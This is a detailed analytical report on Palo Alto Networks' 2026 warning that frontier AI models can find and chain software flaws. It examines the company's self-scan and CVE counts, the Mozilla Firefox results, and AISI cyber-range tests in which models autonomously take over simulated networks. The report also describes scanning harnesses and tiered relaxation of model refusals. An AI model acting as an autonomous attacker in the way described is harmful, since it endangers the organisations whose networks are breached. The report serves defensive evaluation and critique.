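# Palo Alto Networks' May 2026 warning about autonomous AI attackers

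## What Palo Alto Networks said and which models it had tested

In May 2026 Palo Alto Networks, a California cybersecurity company, warned that the newest AI models can find software flaws and link them into attacks largely on their own, and that attackers would have similar models within months. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had given the company early access to models they withheld from the general public, and its engineers had spent part of the spring running those models on the company's own code. Palo Alto Networks also sells a security service built on such models, which it promoted in the same posts as the warning.

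Palo Alto Networks makes firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network, and software that protects cloud systems, employees' computers and logins. According to TechTarget's *AI security risks force CIOs to rethink strategy*, the company's Unit 42 division assesses threats to customers in advance, responds to break-ins and manages security operations centers, the teams that watch a network for intruders. Unit 42 also publishes research on the attackers it encounters. The company's warning draws on both its own tests of AI models and real intrusions at its customers.

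### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same front-door lock to thousands of apartment buildings, and a sharp tug on the handle opens it. The defect is the vulnerability, and the tug is the exploit, which in software is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. The replacement part that the manufacturer sends out is the patch. The defect is a zero-day until that part exists. Once the manufacturer has announced the problem and shipped the part, the defect is an N-day in every building where nobody has fitted it, and burglars can learn about it from the announcement.

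Exploit chaining means combining several lesser vulnerabilities into one serious attack. Suppose a building has a mailroom window that does not latch, and the caretaker keeps the key to the storage cellar in the mailroom. An inspector who checked the window and the key separately might call both problems minor, but a burglar could climb through the window, take the key and empty the cellar. Companies hire experts to look for such routes into their own systems, which is called penetration testing.

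A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It becomes an agent when it plans and takes a series of actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. To search a large body of code, engineers build a scanning harness, software that gives the model code and context, directs the search and checks the findings.

### The models and the two access programs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had explicitly trained the model to break into software, and that the skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They tested whether models could exploit already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model,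 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment.

Anthropic held the model back because of that jump. In the 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. It chose instead to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were the only standalone security vendors among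 the launch partners, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*.

Anthropic has since widened access, adding about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it said it would move existing members into a larger program, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, that lets vetted security teams apply for newer Mythos models at three levels of access. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level.

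OpenAI launched its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026). The program mainly adjusts what a model will refuse, rather than withholding the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as code review and malware analysis. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for authorized penetration tests and similar work, under closer monitoring. Neowin saw OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's, since OpenAI had opened its previous security model to thousands of developers while Anthropic chose only a few.

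Palo Alto Networks named Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber in its warning that attackers would soon have "these capabilities". The warning means something different for each model because they were not equally available. Anthropic was already offering Opus 4.7 to ordinary business customers, though it considered its public models weaker than Mythos Preview at finding the subtlest flaws and at exploiting them. OpenAI had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less, and said it did not intend the preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, which had come out two weeks earlier. Only Mythos had underlying abilities that the public could not yet use in any form.

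### Four publications in four weeks

The May warning was the third of four texts, and the wording shifted along the way.

The first was Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), dated 17 April, which contains most of what the company said later. Hundreds of its engineers had been assessing the new models, which had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. The models could also chain flaws, and the guide outlines an example in which two medium-severity vulnerabilities and one low-severity vulnerability became a single critical exploit. The guide still only predicted that attacks would speed up, as attackers built autonomous agents and work that had taken days or weeks soon took minutes. It also predicted that models with deep security skills would be commonplace within six months.

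Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models*, also from April, is the most careful of the four. Unit 42 reported that the models were strong when they could read a program's source code, but only marginally better than public models when they had just the compiled version that a computer runs. It expected AI to speed up familiar attacks and run them against many targets at once, not to invent entirely new techniques. Unit 42 called its step-by-step picture of an AI-run intrusion a thought experiment.

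Then came Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) on 7 May, a shorter post with a more urgent tone. It made four claims:

- Discovery at scale: three weeks of analysis with the models matched a full year of manual penetration testing and covered more ground.
- Exploit chaining: the models link several lower-severity flaws into a single critical attack, in ways that traditional scanning tools cannot.
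- Faster attacks: with AI assistance, the time from an attacker's first entry to exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's network, has fallen to as little as 25 minutes.
- An unsupervised attack surface: employees are running AI agents and producing AI-written code that most of their employers cannot see, and each of these gives attackers another possible way in.

The May post made the claim about speed in the present tense rather than the future tense and added a number. Its last claim, about what employees run on their own desktops, was largely new. The April guide had warned about attackers who get inside through compromised software suppliers and poorly protected AI infrastructure.

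In April the company also credited models like Mythos with roughly a 50% improvement in "coding efficiency" over Anthropic's previous best. In May it extended the same 50% figure to the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI together, and called it the threshold at which an assistant becomes an autonomous operator. The company did not explain in either post how the improvement was measured. Anand Oswal, an executive vice-president of the company, was more cautious when Das (2026), in *Future cyberattacks will be autonomously run by AI*, interviewed him in June. He said there is no standard for measuring how well a model finds vulnerabilities, so he was inferring better flaw-finding from better coding, which he called an approximation. That inference is reasonable, but it is not enough to establish a threshold.

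The fourth text, the 13 May update to Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), gave the first countable results. A scan of more than 130 of the company's products had led to 26 new entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities. The update also shortened the forecast to three to five months and set out four steps for defenders. The company said explicitly that it had tested Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that no single model found everything. It repeated Unit 42's qualification, which the 7 May post had left out, that the models had so far found new attacks but no new attack techniques.

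The company's statements about how long it had tested the models are not quite consistent. On 7 May it said it had had early access to the latest models for "several months", but on 13 May it wrote that it had begun testing Mythos on 7 April, only a month before the first statement. The true figure for Mythos probably lies between the two. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) reproduced a statement from the day of the Glasswing launch in which Lee Klarich, the company's chief product and technology officer, said it had already had the model for "the past few weeks". The company's guide of 17 April described "less than three weeks" of results, which also fits a start in March better than one ten days earlier. The "several months" may include earlier models, perhaps from OpenAI's program, but the company has not explained the figure. Either way, the company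 had tested Mythos for weeks rather than many months when it issued the May warning.

### What the company left unpublished

None of the four texts describes how the tests worked, including which code the models searched in those three weeks, how many people worked alongside them, or how the company decided what a year of penetration testing would have found. These gaps make it hard to assess the best-known claim, which compares the three weeks with a year of manual testing. If many of the "hundreds" of engineers took part, the three weeks may have involved a great deal of human labor. The comparison also depends on how large a team the company had in mind for the year of manual testing.

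The posts also omit success rates, false positives (reported flaws that aren't real) and costs, though journalists reported some of these numbers. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time in internal tests. It also reported that about 30% of findings were false positives on average, and that this rate varied widely with the context researchers supplied. Klarich told Axios that the work had still required extensive human expertise. Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, told The Information that the company had "very quickly" used more than $1 million worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model. The 70% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which flaws the models tried to exploit and how many tries they had.

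Palo Alto Networks never published results for each model. Klarich told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws, and in August the company's *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) repeated that models have different strengths, again without a breakdown. This is the most serious omission for anyone trying to judge the warning. If Opus 4.7 accounted for much of the year's worth of findings, attackers could already buy a good part of that ability, subject to the model's safeguards, whereas defenders had more time if nearly all the findings came from Mythos.

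The company also ran the models against Cortex, its own line of detection software, to look for gaps, according to *The Clock Is Running*, a post on its blog (De Angelo, 2026). The 13 May update reported "high protection coverage" from early tests of this kind but gave no percentage.

Some silence is reasonable, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Totals and error rates carry much less of that risk, and others in Project Glasswing published them. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reported that the company's work involved 11 experts, more than 500 hours and over 40 billion tokens in a month. Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical; 90.6% were real, and 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Cloudflare, which runs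 a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, said that hedged guesses far outnumber solid reports in AI findings, but that Mythos Preview was a clear improvement because it could often prove that a flaw was real.

### Tests are not attacks

A company that tests a model on its own products has the source code, permission to search it, a purpose-built harness and experts to discard bad findings, and nobody is trying to stop the search. Such a test shows what a model can do in favorable conditions, but not how often criminals use such models or how far they get against a monitored network.

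The May claims about discovery and chaining come from tests of this kind. The 25-minute figure refers to "AI-assisted scenarios", which doesn't make clear whether anyone had seen a real attacker move that fast. The claim about employees' AI tools concerns how companies work and does not depend on frontier models. Unit 42 had written in April that incidents involving AI were still a very small percentage of the attacker activity it tracked.

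Reports of attacks using AI agents came later in the year. In August, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported Unit 42's view that the first waves had begun. In September, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an intruder whose agents breached a company's network within hours. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) covered several campaigns in which attackers' agents relied on standard tools.

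## The scan of the company's own products

The scan of Palo Alto Networks' own products is the easiest evidence behind the May warning to check, because it led to public security advisories. The advisories confirm that the company found and fixed far more flaws than usual that month. They give weaker support to the claim that three weeks of work with AI models equaled a year of penetration testing, and they do not quite match the company's headline figure of 26 CVEs (numbered entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities).

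### How a model-assisted scan works

Software that searches code for flaws is decades old. Static analyzers read source code without running it and flag dangerous patterns, such as copying data into a space that may be too small for it. Fuzzers run a program on large amounts of malformed input to try to make it crash. Both kinds of tool struggle to find mistakes of logic. Suppose a web application asks for a password on its settings page but not on the page that exports the same settings. Every line of code is valid and nothing crashes, so finding the flaw requires understanding why the password is there. A language model can often infer that from the code and its documentation. Lee Klarich, the company's product and technology chief, told Axios that the models seemed especially good at understanding the "logic" of applications.

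Engineers start a scan by giving a model some code and telling it what the product does, where outside data enters it, and which parts an attacker could reach. The model returns a list of suspected flaws, some of which are wrong. People or other programs then try to confirm each one, ideally by producing an input that triggers it, and merge reports of the same flaw. Developers write patches for the confirmed flaws. If customers have to install a patch themselves, the company publishes an advisory, usually with a CVE number and a CVSS score, the standard severity rating from 0 to 10.

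The scanning harness ties these steps together. Palo Alto Networks has published little about its own harness, but Microsoft announced a comparable system, MDASH, in the same week. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks Find Many Vulnerabilities by Using AI*, MDASH coordinates more than 100 specialized agents running on several models. Some agents propose flaws, others debate whether an attacker could exploit them, and a final stage tries to build an input that triggers the bug. A finding reaches a human engineer only after these stages. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* says the system helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows, four of them critical.

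Microsoft also tested MDASH on old versions of two Windows components with known flaws. SecurityWeek reported that the system found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one component and all of them in the other. Such a test gives some idea of how much a scan misses, although the models' training data may have included the published fixes. Palo Alto Networks reported no similar test in its May posts.

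Klarich said a model alone was not enough. "These models aren't magic," he told Axios, adding that his staff had spent a tremendous amount of time on the harness that connects the models to the code. He said the models also needed context and the company's threat intelligence, or its knowledge of what real attackers do. He did not explain how the threat intelligence helped, but it presumably directs the search toward the parts of a product that attackers target and helps rank the results.

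His third reason was that different models find different flaws. Palo Alto Networks attributed this to differences in training and concluded that finding all the flaws would take several models. That may be too optimistic, because if each model finds flaws that the others miss, all of them together have probably missed some too. The company was already rescanning its products when it published the first results.

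### The May disclosure

Klarich's post of 13 May gave the results of a "full, initial scan" of more than 130 products. The month's advisories listed 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a typical month. He wrote that attackers were not exploiting any of them. The company had already fixed the important flaws in the cloud services it runs, and patches were ready for the products customers run.

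On these figures, each CVE covers almost three issues on average. At least eight of the published entries cover more than one flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0262 PAN-OS*, for example, groups multiple flaws that let an outsider disrupt a firewall running PAN-OS, the company's firewall operating system. Its *CVE-2026-0261 PAN-OS* groups multiple flaws that give an administrator more power than intended. The post did not itemize the 75 issues, so people outside the company can check the number of CVEs but not the number of issues.

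The grouping also complicates the "seven times" in the headlines. Axios compared the 75 issues with a usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month. SecurityWeek gave 5 to 10 as the usual number of advisories, each of which can cover several vulnerabilities, so the sevenfold increase probably compares two different units. Anthropic wrote of "over five times as many patches as usual", which fits a comparison of 26 CVEs with Palo Alto Networks' own figure of fewer than five in a normal month. With SecurityWeek's figure, 26 would be 2.6 to 5.2 times the usual number.

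It is also uncertain how much of this was AI's work. Klarich credited the models with "the majority" of the findings. Marc Benoit, the company's chief information security officer, went further, telling SecurityWeek that the release was "a direct result" of internal research using frontier models. SecurityWeek reported in the same article that outside researchers had found some of the flaws. A majority of 26 could be anywhere from 14 to 25. If it was 14, the other 12 would still be more than double a normal month by the company's own count, and a general push to find bugs would explain part of the increase.

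### A year of testing in three weeks

Palo Alto Networks made the claim about speed before these results, first in the April guide and again on 7 May. Anand Oswal put it more loosely in his June interview with Das, saying that the first two to three weeks of using Mythos turned up what would have taken researchers "maybe a full year's worth" of manual testing.

The result could change completely depending on the baseline for staff, which is missing. Suppose 200 of the company's "hundreds" of engineers worked on the tests full time for three weeks. That is 600 weeks of labor, about as much as twelve penetration testers supply in a year. On those assumptions, the work would have finished much sooner but taken no less labor. The real amount of labor may have been far lower, closer to the 500-odd hours that Tenable reported.

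The company did not say whether it compared the scan with a year of penetration testing by the number of flaws found or by their severity. A scan could match the testing on one measure and fall well short on the other. Penetration testers usually have limited time to break into a running system, and they report the routes that worked. A code scan can cover a whole product and find flaws that an outsider would have trouble reaching.

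Anthropic wrote on 7 April, the stated start date, that many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. The company therefore probably had the model before then, and if so, the three weeks could fall entirely within the period when it had access.

Other models may have contributed to the scan. The April guide credited "frontier AI" in general and listed OpenAI's latest models among those tested, whereas Oswal mentioned only Mythos. In a Glasswing launch statement printed by SecurityBrief, the company said Mythos had identified complex vulnerabilities that earlier models "missed entirely". Mythos was probably the main contributor, but the company had found no single model sufficient, so it is unlikely that all the results came from Mythos.

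The May advisories allow a rough check of the year-for-three-weeks claim. Their 26 CVEs are a little over five months' worth at the normal rate of fewer than five a month, or less on SecurityWeek's figure, and came from a scan that had run for at least five weeks by then. The comparison is loose because a normal month includes reports from outsiders, and many of the scan's findings may never have received a CVE. It makes the claim plausible as the impression of experienced staff, but the claim is not a measurement, and the ratio is not a sound basis for predicting what another company would get.

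### The dispute over the count

Soon after the May post, the security blog flyingpenguin compared it with the company's public advisory feed and found 23 CVEs, not 26. The feed also had one notice passing on fixes for Chromium, the open-source browser code behind the company's Prisma Browser. The blog's count is correct, since an automatic email that the company sent to customers on 13 May lists the same 23 CVEs and the same notice. Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), a Japanese page for its partners, reproduces the email.

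The published entries run from CVE-2026-0238 to CVE-2026-0265, but flyingpenguin found no pages for five of the numbers in that range. The Japanese page also contains a notice of 26 upcoming CVEs that predates the advisories. The most likely explanation is that the company held back a few entries late in the process and didn't update the total in its post. flyingpenguin wondered whether some were waiting for another vendor. Despite the error, the 23 published CVEs are still more than four times the usual volume.

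A second discrepancy concerns CyberArk, an identity-security company that Palo Alto Networks had recently acquired. Klarich wrote that the total excluded CyberArk vulnerabilities, which CyberArk discloses through its own process. But three of the 23 CVEs are in Trust Protection Foundation, which came with CyberArk and which the Palo Alto Networks partner page labels as a CyberArk product. flyingpenguin calculated that the count drops to 20 without them. Klarich may have meant to exclude only products whose flaws CyberArk still announces separately. If so, the scan may have found more than the post reported, since it covered CyberArk products, according to SecurityWeek. The objection to the post's wording is valid, but it doesn't show that the company inflated its results.

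flyingpenguin also pointed out that the company rated none of the flaws critical and only three high. Leaving out the Chromium notice, the remaining entries were 19 medium and one low. These labels are accurate but they understate how serious the flaws could be. A CVSS base score assumes that attackers have a working exploit. Palo Alto Networks takes its labels from an adjusted score, which is lower when nobody has reported one. Church (2026), in *Four PAN-OS CVEs, One Hotfix*, gives both figures for the three high-rated flaws: 9.2 before the adjustment and 7.2 after it.

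Scores of 9.0 and above are critical on the standard scale, which is probably why the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS* (2026) called the same three flaws critical. Flyingpenguin's table appears to list base scores throughout, beside labels that come from the adjusted scores. By base score, three of the 23 CVEs would be critical, 17 high and three medium.

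The CVSS standard allows the adjustment, but as a result, flaws that a company finds before attackers do will nearly always get milder ratings. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* records that one of the May entries went from medium to high after attackers used it. So the absence of critical ratings is weak evidence that the scan found only minor problems. flyingpenguin's argument about preconditions is better. Nine of the 24 entries describe flaws that attackers can exploit only under certain conditions, such as when they already have an administrator's login, a foothold on the victim's computer or a position between two communicating machines, or when the customer has ignored the company's setup advice.

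The flaws are of familiar types, including buffer overflows, faulty certificate checks and commands injected by an administrator, and Palo Alto Networks itself wrote that the models had found no new attack techniques. Flyingpenguin's broadest complaint is that commercial static analyzers have been finding such flaws for over twenty years. But those tools don't find every flaw of a given type. These flaws were still present in products on sale, and the blog did not show that an older tool would have caught them. In a case Anthropic reported, automated tests had run a line of code in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching a 16-year-old flaw in it.

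A fairer complaint is that the company published no comparison with a similar search using conventional tools. Hundreds of good engineers searching 130 products with those tools would also have found more than five flaws in a month, so it is impossible to tell from the May figures how much of the result came from the models and how much from the number of people searching.

flyingpenguin's last example is a flaw that the scan apparently did not catch in time. On 5 May the company disclosed CVE-2026-0300, a critical flaw in a login portal on its firewalls, which likely state-backed attackers were already exploiting. The first known attempt dates from 9 April, and the attackers succeeded about a week later. The company did not credit AI with finding this flaw or count it among the 26. A single miss says little about how much the scan overlooked, especially when the attackers started so early.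 It does show that a company could have the best available models and hundreds of engineers looking at its code and still learn of its most urgent flaw that spring from an attack.

Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit. Benoit had already addressed part of it when he told SecurityWeek that "volume does not equal severity" and that the point was to find problems before anyone exploited them.

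### The batches after May

The company told Japanese partners on its partner page to expect about as many advisories in later months as in May. The monthly number fell after May but stayed above its earlier level.

For June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Palo Alto Networks security advisory (AV26-583)* (2026) lists only the browser and an add-on for two products in the Cortex line. In July the company fixed 13 flaws of its own and more than 500 that Google had patched in Chromium, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks Patches 13 Vulnerabilities*. *Palo Alto Networks Addresses Multiple Vulnerabilities in Key Security Products* (2026), from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports 11 flaws for August. The company's own list shows at least nine CVEs for September and 12 for October, not counting Chromium notices. Further advisories in late October and on 25 November dealt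 with flaws in outside components, such as PHP and the Linux kernel, and are unrelated to the scan.

From July to October, the monthly batches were about half the size of May's and roughly double what the company had called usual. Many of the flaws were minor. Of the ten PAN-OS entries that the Dutch national cyber security center, NCSC-NL (2026), listed for July, four scored below 3 and only one scored above 7.

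This pattern is consistent with the first scan clearing a backlog and the rescans finding what was left. It would look much the same if the company had put fewer people on the job after May, and the published totals do not show how many of the later flaws the models found. The extra scanning also did not always keep the company ahead of attackers. According to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026), a company employee discovered the most serious flaw in the October batch, but the company had already seen what it called "very limited exploitation" by the time the advisory came out.

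### Mozilla's Firefox result

Mozilla published a result in April for its Firefox browser that is easier to interpret, because it had already searched Firefox with an earlier model. Starting in February, its security team used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. The scan found 22 confirmed flaws, 14 of them high severity, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* (2026), and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. The team then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities from that evaluation, about twelve times as many as the earlier scan had found.

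The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Mozilla had several weeks to improve its methods between the two scans, and the second may have covered more of the browser. But after the first scan, Mozilla had already fixed some of the flaws that were easiest for a model to find, which should have made the second scan harder. An increase this large is difficult to explain by better preparation alone, and it supports Palo Alto Networks' statement that Mythos found flaws earlier models had missed.

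Mozilla's flaws may also have been more serious. The website corsummit reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. That puts about two-thirds in the top group, compared with three of 23 at Palo Alto Networks. But the two organizations use different scales, and the gap shrinks or disappears with Palo Alto Networks' base scores. Firefox is also a harder target in one respect, because its source code is public and outside researchers have searched it for years. Many of the bugs were in well-protected parts of the browser that fuzzers do not cover evenly, according to VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April*.

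Mozilla was clearer than Palo Alto Networks about where its numbers came from. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox during April, of which 271 came from the Mythos evaluation and 152 from other work. Palo Alto Networks' "majority" is too imprecise for readers to calculate a similar breakdown. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 (Mozilla, 2026) also names who reported each listed CVE. One entry credits a group using Claude from Anthropic, and the next few credit individual researchers.

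The work at Mozilla also took a lot of human effort. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", but he warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else" to get through the findings (quoted in Willison, 2026).

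## From single flaws to attacks that run without a person

Security advisories list flaws one at a time, but an attacker can combine several. In its 7 May post, Palo Alto Networks called AI models' ability to link flaws "more consequential" than their ability to find them, and described the models as autonomous operators. Other companies' tests support the claim about linking. The claim about autonomy went further than the company's own results. By December, however, a British government institute had shown that newer models could take over a well-secured test network without human help, as long as nobody was guarding it.

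### Why minor flaws can add up

A security team with hundreds of open flaws can't fix them all at once, so it usually starts with those that have the highest CVSS scores. Each score rates one flaw by itself. The team may patch every critical flaw within days and leave the medium and low ones for months, which is sensible as long as nobody can combine those flaws in an attack.

That approach fails in the April example from Palo Alto Networks, in which two medium-severity flaws and one low-severity flaw combined into a single critical exploit. A team working down its list would leave all three flaws for last. A flaw often gets a lower score because an attacker needs something else first, such as a piece of information or slightly more access than the designers intended. Once another minor flaw supplies it, the low score no longer reflects the danger.

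No one can check every combination of flaws by hand. A hundred minor flaws make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, often because the flaws are in unrelated products. Penetration testers use experience to pick the few worth trying. A model that reads code quickly can try many more. Chains that run through several vendors' products are even harder to spot, because each vendor scores only the flaws in its own products. But a defender can break a chain by patching any one of its flaws, and the easiest one to fix may have the lowest severity score.

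Cloudflare's experience suggests that Palo Alto Networks did not exaggerate this ability. Buntz (2026) reports in *Post-Mythos, defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* that Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into working exploits in tests on more than fifty of the company's code repositories. Cloudflare got these results with an elaborate harness in which about fifty agents searched in parallel, each for one type of flaw, and a different model tried to disprove every finding. Without the harness, a model asked to find bugs in a large repository covered less than one percent of the code. An attacker who wanted similar results would probably need a similar harness.

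Chaining also requires enough flaws to combine. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, reported that Mythos had found one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. According to Buntz, Stenberg called the model's rollout "an amazingly successful marketing stunt." One flaw can't form a chain within curl, but an attacker could still combine it with flaws in other software. Stenberg's result suggests that chaining is a bigger danger in code that nobody has searched thoroughly.

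### Degrees of autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for very different amounts of human involvement. At the low end, a human attacker asks a model to explain some code or draft a deceptive email, then decides what to do with the answer. With more autonomy, a person sets a goal, such as taking control of a particular network, and the model chooses the steps, carries them out and corrects its mistakes. At the high end, AI runs the whole attack without human direction, from choosing the victim to using the stolen data.

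The tests behind the May post were mainly searches of the company's own code. They show that a model can pursue a goal set by a person when finding flaws and turning them into exploits, which is one part of an attack. The company published no results on whether a model could break into a monitored network, move through it unnoticed and steal data.

Unit 42 wrote in April that frontier models already know how to hack and can do it autonomously. In its hypothetical example, however, a person reviews the research on the victim, sends the deceptive emails and later reads a summary of what the AI has stolen. The AI handles most of what happens in between. The attack still serves a human's goal, and the phrase "autonomous operator" fits it reasonably well.

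Anand Oswal went further in June, when he told Das that future attacks would be "autonomously run by AI". He said this was clear from what the company was already seeing, but he did not describe such an attack.

Even the intermediate degree of autonomy would let someone attack many organizations at once just by setting goals, so the supply of skilled hackers would limit the number of attacks much less. But a person would still choose the victims and collect the money, and the police could look for that person.

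### The 50% threshold

The claim that a roughly 50% improvement in "coding efficiency" turns an assistant into an operator is poorly supported, because the company never defined the measure and changed the baseline between April and May. In June, Oswal again spoke only of Mythos, and he described its ability to write code rather than its efficiency.

"Efficiency" could refer to the number of tasks a model completes, the time it needs or the tokens it uses, and the choice affects how large an improvement sounds. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast that the best scores would rise from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to 87% in early 2026, and finds it largely accurate. A company could describe that rise as a 45% increase in problems solved or, more dramatically, as a drop of about two-thirds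 in failures, from 40 to 13 per hundred.

A more basic problem is that 50% is an amount of change, while a threshold is a level of ability. The next generation of models could also be 50% better than the last, but it couldn't cross the same threshold again. To support the claim, the company would have to state what a model can do above the threshold but not below it, and test models on both sides.

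A better argument for something like a threshold, which the company did not make, is that an intrusion takes many steps and a model working alone has to get through all of them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model cannot retry any of them. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 95%, it will finish about 19% of the time, and at 99%, about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry and some steps are harder than others. But they show how steady progress in basic skills could take models from almost never finishing an attack to usually finishing it. Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the number of working exploits rose from two to 181, also shows that success at a difficult task can grow by much more than 50%.

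The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that the latest models continue long-term trends rather than mark a sudden jump. Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, are less conclusive. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

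The test was also nearly too easy for them. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI therefore could not measure how far above the trend the model was.

AISI's estimates give some support to Oswal's inference that models that code better also find flaws better. Data from METR, a research nonprofit, imply that the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's February figure of 4.7 months for security tasks. The two skills have grown at similar rates, so progress in one is a rough guide to progress in the other. But at AISI's rate, the length of tasks grows by 50% in less than three months. By this measure a 50% gain is ordinary progress, and nothing suggests a change in kind.

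### Simulated attacks on undefended networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the takeover of a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

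Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the simulation that resembles an ordinary office network, so the failure provides little evidence about how well it would handle industrial equipment.

In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because with so few attempts, it would come out at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before, so a real improvement is more likely.

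Buntz wrote that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and could not solve Cooling Tower. AISI's post and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* both give three of ten for The Last Ones. AISI's own figure is the better one to use. The lower number may come from an earlier round of testing, but Buntz does not explain it.

According to AISI's figure, GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos that the institute tested. This fits the research group Epoch AI's explanation of why people disagreed about the two models that spring. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that many of the tests were too easy for both models to reveal a difference. Epoch AI considers the later version much better at developing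 exploits. The tie means that some of the ability Palo Alto Networks warned about was already present in a model that OpenAI offered to the public, though with safeguards.

These results come from ranges with no security staff or defensive software, where models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The models also started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI still listed the same gaps in its ranges.

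The tests may also have understated what the models could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still getting further with more tokens when it reached the limit.

### The hardened network

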